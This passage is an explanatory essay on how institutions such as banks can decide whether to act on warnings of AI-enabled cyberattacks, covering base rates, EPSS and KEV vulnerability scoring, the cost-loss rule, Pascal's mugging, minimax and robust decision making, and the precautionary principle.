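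An analyst can avoid this problem by deciding which warnings to count before looking at their outcomes. For example, the analyst might count every emergency advisory that one agency issued over five years. If there were 60, and mass harm followed three (invented figures), the rule of succession would give an estimate of 4/62, or 6.5%, with a 90% range of about 2% to 12%. Including routine cases lowers the estimate, and the larger sample narrows the range.

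The estimate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar to the new one. Even among the six warnings, the choice of class changes the estimate a great deal.

| Reference class | Cases with mass harm | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six warnings | 2 of 6 | 37.5% | 13% to 66% |
| Newly disclosed flaws in common software (WannaCry's flaw, BlueKeep, Log4Shell) | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25% to 90% |
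| Warnings about a date or a hostile state (Michelangelo, Conficker, Shields Up) | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1% to 53% |

A bank that chooses its reference class after seeing these results could defend almost any budget. It should choose the class based on features that plausibly affect the harm, such as whether an attack can spread without human help, and write down its reason. If two classes seem equally reasonable, reporting both estimates is more honest than averaging them, which hides the disagreement.

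### Counting exploited flaws

The security field partly avoided this problem by counting flaws instead of warnings. Its older standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not estimate whether anyone will exploit it. In November 2021, CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. Federal agencies had to fix each one by a set date.

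The catalogue held 1,814 flaws in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. In June, CISA (2026) replaced the original rules with a directive that also accounts for whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. Mascellino's (2026) *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that, for the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to install the patch and must check whether an intruder got in first.

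KEV records past exploitation, so it can't help with a flaw that attackers have not yet used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to fill that gap with a daily estimate, for each published flaw, of the probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days. The estimates come from a machine-learning model trained on past exploitation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of the model's inputs, including the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, mentions online and publicly available exploit code. The score does not account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences a particular organisation has.

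*Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, shows how much the system's predictions can reduce repair work. An organisation that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix about half of all flaws. It would cover 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the flaws it fixed would be among those exploited. If it used EPSS to choose flaws instead, it could get roughly the same coverage by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those it fixed would be among those exploited.

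In an outside test, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) found a smaller and less consistent advantage. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
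| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 of 38,368 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 of 15,141 | 3 | 4 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included two of the 40 on average. EPSS caught 16, about eight times as many, but missed the other 24. Thousands of flaws shared the CVSS score at the cutoff, so the CVSS result depended partly on how the researchers broke the tie. The best possible tie-break would have raised the CVSS figure for 2025 to nine, still well below EPSS's 16. For early 2026, the CVSS figure could have been anything from one to five, so that period doesn't show which system was better.

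The test also put EPSS at a disadvantage in one respect, because it compared predictions of exploitation within 30 days with KEV listings within 180 days. Attackers may exploit a flaw that CISA never lists.

Speed is a more serious limitation. By the thirtieth day CISA had listed 92 of the 2025 flaws, more than twice as many as it added over the next 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe one flaw whose EPSS probability rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% three weeks later. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) found that only about 83% of the 245 flaws CISA added to the catalogue in 2025 had a score by the time a defender needed one.

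Version 5 of EPSS appeared in June 2026, after the period covered by the outside test. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company sells support for EPSS, so another outside test would be valuable.

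These systems also provide a much broader reference class than the six famous warnings. Only 0.10% of the 2025 flaws in the outside test later entered KEV, or about 1 in 960. This is lower than 37.5% mostly because agencies issue national warnings about very few flaws and choose the ones that look worst. The rate also depends on how harm is defined. EPSS's data show attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws every month, including old ones, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue in all of 2025. For EPSS, exploitation includes attempts that sensors record anywhere on the internet, which may have hurt nobody.

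### What transfers to a new AI capability

Some AI warnings fit the existing system well. If a model finds a flaw in ordinary software and the vendor publishes it, the flaw can receive an EPSS score like any other, and CISA can add it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once attackers use it. For a period when AI speeds up attacks, Anthropic's security team has recommended patching everything in KEV first and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, as quoted in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*. An institution must still find out whether it uses the software and whether attackers can reach it.

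An agency could also apply this counting method to AI warnings by recording each one on the day it appears, with a definition of the harm and a date for checking whether it occurred. After several years, the agency would have a sample that wasn't skewed toward famous warnings.

EPSS's predictions don't transfer to a capability with no history, because EPSS is trained on thousands of exploited flaws with known features. A model's general ability to break into networks is not a flaw in a particular product, so it has no vendor, description or exploit code for EPSS to use. A secret weakness in an encryption method also has no public entry to score. Warnings about AI-assisted biology or faulty medical advice need their own reference classes, because those harms happen in different ways.

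Past rates may also be too low if AI changes what attackers can do. If no worm followed BlueKeep because reliable attack code was hard to write, a model that can write such code would make BlueKeep a poor guide to the next similar flaw. Cases where attackers had the means but no motive, which may include Shields Up, would remain more relevant.

KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July. More exploitation could explain it, but so could faster reporting or a change in how CISA chooses entries. Until the cause is clearer, an institution can start from the old cases when estimating the base rate for a new AI threat, but it should allow for a wider range than the one calculated from those cases.

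## How likely a threat must be before acting pays

Suppose a bank puts its chance of harm somewhere between 5% and 55%, and a measure would save money on average whenever the threat is likelier than 3%. The bank can buy the measure without narrowing its estimate, because it only needs to know whether the chance exceeds 3%. That threshold comes from costs and losses, which a bank often knows better than it knows its attackers.

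Weather forecasters worked out how to calculate the probability at which a threat justifies action. Anders Ångström studied the problem in 1922, and J. C. Thompson and Allan Murphy extended the work in papers published in 1952 and 1977, respectively.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower hears that there may be frost tonight. Heating the orchard costs *C*. Frost would cause a loss *L* in an unheated orchard, and heating prevents a share *e* of that loss. If the probability of frost is *p*, the average costs are:

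without heating: *pL*

with heating: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

Heating is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *peL*. Dividing both sides by *eL* gives the cost-loss rule:

act if *p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If heating costs $2,000 and prevents 80% of a $50,000 loss, the threshold is 2,000/40,000, or 5%. A grower who heats on twenty nights that each have a 5% chance of frost spends $40,000. On average, frost comes on one of those nights and heating prevents $40,000 of damage, so the grower breaks even despite nineteen false alarms.

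In practice, the threshold for acting is often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-to-loss ratios from several studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the crop even if the chance of rain is 4%.

*C* should include staff time, disruption and the harm done if a false alarm weakens the response to later warnings. The probability and the costs must also cover the same period. If a measure lasts five years, a threshold of 18.5% over its lifetime equals about 4% a year.

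### A bank with two possible measures

Suppose a bank receives a warning about an AI-assisted attack that would cost the bank $100 million if it did nothing. All figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars.

Fundamentals, such as better backups and access control, cost the bank 1, net of their everyday benefits. They cut the loss from an attack from 100 to 60, whatever form it takes. A targeted countermeasure costs 10 and prevents 90% of the remaining loss, but only if the attack takes the form the warning describes.

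| | No threat | Threat as described | Threat in another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fundamentals | 1 | 61 | 61 |
| Targeted measure alone | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Both | 11 | 17 | 71 |

For example, if the bank takes both measures and the attack happens as described, it pays 11 for the measures and still loses 6, for a total of 17.

Fundamentals prevent a loss of 40, so their threshold is a 1/40, or 2.5%, probability of the threat in any form. Once the bank has fundamentals, the targeted measure can prevent 90% of the remaining 60, which is 54. Its threshold is a 10/54, or 18.5%, probability of the threat in the described form. If the bank thinks half of all such attacks would take that form, the overall probability of attack must be above 37% for the targeted measure to pay.

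The average cost of each choice is the sum of its costs in the three situations, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance of described form | Chance of another form | Wait | Fundamentals | Targeted alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | **2.0** | 2.2 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 15.0 | **10.0** | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| 30% | 5% | 35.0 | 22.0 | 18.0 | **15.8** |

The targeted measure alone is rarely the best choice. If the described attack has a 20% chance of happening, the targeted measure costs less on average than taking both measures only when the chance of any other form of attack is below 0.5%. A bank would need to be very confident in the warning's details to skip its backups.

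A bank whose estimate runs from 5% to 55% can therefore buy fundamentals at once, since the whole range is above the 2.5% threshold. It cannot yet decide on the targeted measure, because the 18.5% threshold for that measure lies inside the range. More evidence is worth paying for only if it could move the estimate across 18.5%.

### How far the thresholds move

The thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed costs and losses used to calculate them. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

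| Assumption changed | Threshold for fundamentals | Threshold for adding the targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| Loss is 50 | 5% | 37% |
| Loss is 200 | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Loss is 1,000 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| Fundamentals prevent 20% of the loss, not 40% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Fundamentals prevent 60% of the loss | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| Targeted measure stops 50% of the remaining loss, not 90% | 2.5% | 33.3% |

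Doubling the loss halves both thresholds. Better fundamentals raise the threshold for the targeted measure, because the measure then prevents less loss. A bank with poor backups therefore has a stronger case for emergency spending than a well-prepared one, although fixing the backups is cheaper.

Most of these changes don't alter the decision about fundamentals. With a 10% chance of attack, they are worth their cost in every row. The targeted measure would be worth its cost only if the loss were at least 200, so a bank considering it should spend its analysts' time estimating the loss and assessing whether the measure would work.

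### When the loss is unknown

A warning may give no figure for severity either. The institution should then calculate the threshold from the average loss, which can be much larger than the typical loss. Suppose the bank estimates a 90% chance that a successful attack would cost 50 and a 10% chance that it would cost 550. The average is 100, so the threshold for the targeted measure is still 18.5%, if the measures prevent the same share of large losses as of small ones. A bank that used the typical loss of 50 would set the threshold at 37%, twice as high as it should be.

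Experts find such losses hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated annual damage from the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the harm per attack. For one type of attack, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor. The experts' estimates of quantities, including damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

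If the bank can't justify an estimate of the average loss, it can assume a probability and calculate how large the loss must be for a measure to pay. At a 5% chance of the described attack, the targeted measure pays only if the loss without any measures would exceed about $370 million. The bank's finance staff can probably judge whether an attack could cost that much, even if they don't know what it would cost.

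### Ruin, and losses that others bear

The cost-loss rule compares averages, which suits a grower who faces frost every winter. It is less suited to a loss that could end the institution, because a bankrupt bank has no later years in which to recover. *Meteorology 5540*, a set of university course notes, describes this as a problem with the rule, since the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin the client may be below the threshold for acting.

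The standard remedy is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker. Richardson shows that the threshold formula keeps the same form and that risk-averse people act at lower probabilities. Suppose the bank has 105 in capital and logarithmic utility, which gives equal weight to equal percentage losses, so that falling from 100 to 50 is as bad as falling from 50 to 25. An attack would leave an unprepared bank with 5 and a bank with fundamentals with 44. The threshold for fundamentals falls from 2.5% to 0.4%. The threshold for adding the targeted measure falls proportionally less, from 18.5% to 12.7%, because fundamentals have already removed most of the danger of ruin.

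Directors can find their threshold without choosing a formula for utility by asking how likely a loss of 100 would have to be before they would pay 10 to be sure of preventing it. If the answer is 4%, that is their threshold for such a measure, although the ratio of the two amounts alone would give 10%.

Customers or patients may also suffer losses that the institution does not pay for. Suppose the attack would cost the bank 100 and its customers another 300, for a total of 400. If the measures protect the bank and its customers equally well, the targeted measure is worth buying for society when the probability of an attack is above 4.6%, but for the bank only when it is above 18.5%. Between those figures, a bank that considers only its own accounts will decline a measure that would benefit the public. This gap is a reason for a regulator to require the measure, share its cost or make the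 bank liable for its customers' losses.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule divides by the loss, so a large enough loss brings the threshold below any nonzero probability. If someone asks for $10 million to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $1,000 trillion in losses, the threshold is one in 100 million. If the listener thinks the catastrophe is less likely than that, the person can lower the threshold further by describing a larger one.

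*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named this problem after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an almost unimaginable number of people. A few symbols are enough to write that number, so the stranger can enlarge the threat enormously without making the story much more complicated. Someone who judges a story's probability by its simplicity therefore can't lower that probability as fast as the threat grows.

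In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him with extra days of life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. In the dialogue, Pascal says the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any story in which one person can affect a vast number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss such stories even when the evidence made them probable enough to take seriously. The objection matters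 for AI because the developer of a powerful system may in fact be able to affect millions of people.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post argued that the tiny probabilities cancel out, because paying the mugger might cause a disaster just as easily as refusing. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, pointing out that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the small difference between them, multiplied by a vast number of lives, still determines the better choice. For an institution, the readers' argument is more useful as a reminder to check whether a precaution could itself cause a disaster. A hospital that disconnects every networked device because of a remote AI threat may immediately endanger patients.

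Another approach, ignoring probabilities below a fixed level, can overlook the combined risk of many unlikely threats. If an institution dismisses 1,000 independent threats because each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it overlooks a 9.5% chance that at least one will occur.

A limit on how much any outcome can count would also stop the mugger, but it would mean refusing some trades that look excellent. In a story from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a devil offers a person with one year to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. After some 50,000 such trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. Anyone who wants to avoid this must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting it.

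Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain choices must do one of three things: give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain, sometimes pass up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the first, known as fanaticism. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, he thinks that rejecting it also has implausible consequences, and that people's intuitions about probabilities are often poor.

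Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a compromise based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to do as well as any given outcome, and more likely for some outcomes. Tarsney shows that when people are already very uncertain about how well the world will go, many gambles with good average outcomes also dominate the safe choice, so a rational person should take them. This does not hold for gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. The result therefore supports the cost-loss rule in ordinary cases without requiring anyone to pay the mugger.

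Most institutions can use the rule without settling this dispute. A 1% chance of a severe cyberattack is the kind of risk people ordinarily insure against. "Pascal's mugging" involves a tiny probability, so a warning does not qualify just because the harm is large. The rule stops being useful when the threshold is far smaller than any probability the institution can estimate. Even after 60 warnings without harm, the rule of succession puts the chance of harm from the next one at 1/62, or 1.6%. A record of that size cannot distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but if the loss is large enough, the decision depends on that difference.

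### An attempt at probabilistic thresholds for AI cyber risk

Several AI companies have set thresholds at which a model's hacking ability would require stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that these thresholds generally contain no explicit probabilities. Most are yes-or-no tests of capability, often with undefined terms such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. A few contain numbers, such as the AI company Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs.

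Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Analysts break a broad threat into measurable parts, draw arrows between them, and give each node probabilities that depend on the nodes leading into it. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

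The inputs would come from tests of AI models, attempts by testers to get past safeguards, intelligence on attackers, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Where data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a small imaginary sample. Suppose an expert thinks employees open 5% of malicious emails, and the analysts count this opinion as a sample of 20 emails, one of which was opened. If employees then open 10 of 100 emails in an actual test, the combined estimate is 11/120, or 9.2%.

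Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access, as their main example. Their sample network links factors such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They gather evidence for both sides. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false positives.

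An example shows how such a network would combine this evidence. Suppose AI writes 60% of the phishing emails a bank receives, and filters miss 10% of those and 4% of the others (invented figures). If the click rates from the experiment apply, the chance that an employee falls for a given phishing email is 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.04 × 0.12, or about 3.4%. If AI's share rises to 90%, the chance increases to about 4.9%.

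Jackson and colleagues have not filled in a full network of this kind or proposed a numerical threshold. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled incidents are scarce, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. They also regard the point at which risk becomes "intolerable" as a question for society that can't be settled with statistics, partly because the companies and governments that control the technology do not bear most of the risk.

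That point differs from the threshold in the cost-loss rule. A society may tolerate a 5% chance of an attack on a bank because banning the technology would cost too much. The bank in the example should still buy fundamentals, because they pay for themselves when the chance of an attack is above 2.5%.

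## Choosing when no probability can be defended

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, or at least a range that lies entirely above or below the threshold. After a warning about a new kind of AI attack, a bank may have neither. Its experts may disagree widely, and its records may contain no similar case.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight pointed out that people use the word "risk" both when they can measure the chance of a loss, as an insurer can with house fires, and when they can't. He reserved the word "uncertainty" for the second case. Planners now often speak of "deep uncertainty", a term that *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

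*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In its best-known example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but they make sense for someone who prefers known odds, because the chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of "blue or yellow" is exactly two thirds.

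The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions experiments in which this pattern was rarer than most researchers assume. It also describes another explanation, which is that outside the laboratory, someone offering a bet often knows more about it than the person accepting it, so it is sensible to avoid odds the other side could manipulate. A hospital has a similar reason for caution when only the seller of a security product has studied the threat.

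### Whether an institution may decline to state a probability

A Bayesian would reply that the bank reveals a probability whenever it decides. In the running example, if the bank wants the lowest average cost and buys fundamentals but declines the targeted measure, it is acting as if the described attack had a chance below 18.5%. If the bank doesn't write down the probability it is relying on, nobody can check it.

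A 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage supports this reply. It shows that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as though they had assigned a probability to every event and chosen the option with the best average result. One condition is that a preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) concludes that any rule that implies no probabilities will sometimes break at least one condition that seems reasonable.

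There are several answers to the Bayesian. A single decision reveals only a limit on the bank's probability, since a bank that declines the targeted measure might believe the chance is 3% or 17%. It might also have declined for another reason, such as a spending freeze. Being undecided also differs from thinking two options equally good. If the bank thought them equal, a small discount on the targeted measure would decide it. A bank that doesn't know whether the chance is 5% or 40% would still be undecided if the price fell from $10 million to $9.9 million. Anderson and Zachary also construct a case in which a common decision rule leads to an option that would not have the lowest average cost under any probabilities, so not every choice can be translated into a probability.

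An institution can therefore reasonably give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, but it has to set some limits on that range to be able to learn from evidence. If a bank's range before a warning is 0% to 100%, Bayes' rule leaves it at 0% to 100% afterwards, however strong the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

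Suppose the bank can defend only a range of 5% to 40% for the probability of the described attack, and puts the chance of an attack in another form at 5%. The table shows the average cost, in millions of dollars, of each choice at both ends of the range.

| | Described attack has a 5% chance | Described attack has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Fundamentals | **7.0** | 28.0 |
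| Targeted measure alone | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Both | 14.3 | **16.4** |

A rule called maximality lets the bank reject an option if some other option is better under every probability in the range. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a discussion post on effective altruism, presents it as a natural extension of choosing the option with the best average. Fundamentals cost less than waiting at every probability in the range, so the bank can reject waiting. It can also reject the targeted measure alone, because buying both always costs less. The rule permits either of the remaining options, which are fundamentals alone and both measures together. Both include fundamentals, so the bank should buy those now, but the range does not determine whether it should add the targeted measure.

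If the bank has to decide at once, it can compare each option's highest average cost within the range. Buying both has the lower maximum, at 16.4 against 28.0 for fundamentals alone. But this method amounts to planning as if the chance were 40%, the top of the range, so the bank should use it only if it takes that figure seriously.

The bank should also compare whole packages, as the table does. The philosopher Adam Elga showed why with two bets on a coin whose bias nobody knows. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. On its own, either bet could average anywhere from a $10 loss to a $15 gain, so maximality allows a person to refuse it. But someone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5. Elga took this as an argument against using probability ranges. Other philosophers replied that some rules for ranges forbid refusing both, and Elga acknowledged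 this in a correction. A bank that considers two security measures at separate meetings could make the same mistake.

### The smallest worst case and the smallest regret

Two older rules use no probabilities. Minimax cost means choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in the same situation. If the attack comes as described, having only fundamentals costs the bank 61 and having both measures costs it 17, so the regret of having only fundamentals is 44.

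| | Regret if no threat | Regret if threat is as described | Regret if threat takes another form | Largest regret | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 83 | 39 | 83 | 100 |
| Fundamentals | 1 | 44 | 0 | 44 | **61** |
| Targeted measure alone | 10 | 3 | 49 | 49 | 110 |
| Both | 11 | 0 | 10 | **11** | 71 |

Under minimax cost the bank buys fundamentals alone, and under minimax regret it buys both measures. The results differ because the rules depend on different columns of the table. Once the bank has fundamentals, its worst case is an attack in another form. The targeted measure is useless there and adds 10 to the cost, so minimax cost rules it out, however likely the described attack is. Minimax regret includes the 44 that a bank with only fundamentals could have saved if the attack comes as described, which is far more than the 11 it wastes by buying both measures when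 no attack comes.

Ignoring probability can be expensive under either rule. If the described attack and an attack of another form each have a 1% chance of happening, buying both costs 11.7 on average, compared with 2.2 for fundamentals alone, yet minimax regret still leads to buying both.

Another weakness of minimax cost, Anderson and Zachary explain, is that one disaster can determine the whole decision even when it costs almost the same under every option. Suppose the bank adds a fourth situation, in which AI-assisted attackers destroy the national payment system and the bank loses 1,000 whatever it has bought. The worst-case costs become 1,000 for waiting, 1,001 for fundamentals, 1,010 for the targeted measure and 1,011 for both. Under minimax cost, the bank would then wait, because of a catastrophe that none of its measures could affect. The regrets in that situation are only 0, 1, 10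 and 11, so a bank using minimax regret would still buy both.

Anderson and Zachary compared minimax cost and minimax regret on problems with three options and two equally likely situations, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, about 4% lower than the 0.343 from minimax cost.

Minimax regret has a weakness too, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a supplier offers to move the bank to a closed network for 20. The move would stop every attack except the one in the warning, and the bank could not combine it with its other measures. The total cost would be 120 if the attack comes as described, and 20 if it takes another form or there is no threat.

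| | Largest regret without the supplier's offer | Largest regret with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 83 | 83 |
| Fundamentals | 44 | **44** |
| Targeted measure alone | 49 | 90 |
| Both | **11** | 51 |
| Closed network | not available | 103 |

The closed network has the largest regret, so the bank rejects it. But with the network available, the lowest possible cost of an attack in another form falls from 61 to 20. That raises the regret of buying both measures to 51, and the bank switches to fundamentals alone. If the supplier withdraws the offer, the bank switches back to buying both, although nothing about the threat or the two measures has changed. Minimax cost avoids this problem because the worst-case cost of fundamentals is 61 with or without the offer.

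### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making, which does not require an institution to agree on a forecast first. The institution begins with a plan, tests it against many possible futures and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis "backward".

The bank could do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. It would first state its goal, its options and what it doesn't know. Suppose it plans to buy only the fundamentals, and counts that plan as a failure in any scenario where adding the targeted measure would have lowered the average cost.

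Next it generates 24 cases by combining four probabilities for the described attack, three sizes of loss and two estimates of how much of the remaining loss the targeted measure would prevent. The other figures stay as they were.

| Loss with no measures | Remaining loss prevented | 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | works | works | works | works |
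| 50 | 90% | works | works | works | fails |
| 100 | 50% | works | works | works | fails |
| 100 | 90% | works | works | fails | fails |
| 200 | 50% | works | works | fails | fails |
| 200 | 90% | works | fails | fails | fails |

The plan fails in nine cases, and the bank looks for what they have in common. In seven of them, the chance of attack is at least 20% and the loss is at least 100. The plan does not fail in only one other case that meets both conditions. The bank's staff can now discuss whether those two conditions hold, which is easier than agreeing on a complete forecast.

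Finally, the bank revises the plan and tests it again. It could buy fundamentals now and add the targeted measure if evidence shows that both conditions hold. The revised plan leads to the wrong choice in three cases instead of nine, provided the bank learns the facts before the attack. In two of the three, the bank doesn't buy a measure that would have been worth its cost, and in the other it buys one that isn't.

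A real analysis uses a computer model and far more cases. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 2007 against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the agency's ability to carry out the plan, and future costs and demand. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

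A statistical search then found that costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of it that reached the groundwater fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any one of these three conditions was absent, the plan generally did well. If the agency kept the same early investments but checked supply and demand every five years and corrected any large gap, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this approach and also decided to expand water recycling and storage early on, which left 25 failures. A larger set of early investments would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

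These figures count cases in a model, not shortages the agency avoided. The researchers chose the 200 cases to cover a wide range of possibilities, not to match how likely each one was, so 120 failures does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The method was useful mainly because it showed which combination of conditions the agency had to worry about. According to Lempert and colleagues, it also helped the agency win support from customers who doubted climate change, since they could accept the plan without accepting a climate forecast.

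RAND also applied the method to terrorism, where the probability of an attack depends on hostile people, as it does with AI-assisted attacks. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack, an assumption many people thought unrealistic. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of cases and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay.

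### The precautionary principle

Governments facing a grave harm of unknown probability often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under the weak form of the principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment uses this form, but only for cost-effective measures. Under the strong form, governments must act against a possible serious harm even if the evidence is thin, and those who want to introduce a technology must often show first that it is safe.

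The weak form of the precautionary principle is easy to accept because it only removes one excuse for delay, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend. The strong form requires action, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is incoherent because precautions carry risks too. For example, a pesticide might cause cancer, but banning it might let mosquitoes spread malaria, so the strong form both requires the ban and forbids it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction because they notice vivid risks and neglect others. He proposes a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody knows.

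The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives the most developed answer, though he concedes that the principle is notoriously hard to define. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats the principle as a template with three parts: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence that the technology causes it, and a recommended precaution. People fill in the parts to suit the case, but the result must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient.

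Consistency means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. If the standard of evidence is that nobody can rule the harm out, the version fails, because nobody can rule out cancer from the pesticide or malaria from the ban. Suppose the standard is instead evidence from animal tests or past cases. If animal tests link the pesticide to cancer, and other countries have banned it without an increase in malaria, this version supports the ban and doesn't count against it. Efficiency then requires choosing the precaution with the smallest drawbacks from those that pass. If keeping the pesticide away from homes protects people equally well, the government should do that instead of banning it.

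Steel's answer meets the charge of incoherence, but much of the dispute then becomes about what standard of evidence to require. People who want a ban will ask for a low standard and manufacturers for a high one, and consistency rules out only self-defeating standards.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how likely that is. They reason that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states' duty to protect the right to life covers uncertain threats as well as proven ones. They add that existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act, deal with narrower harms and do not directly address extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, which leaves the first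 step of their argument open to challenge.

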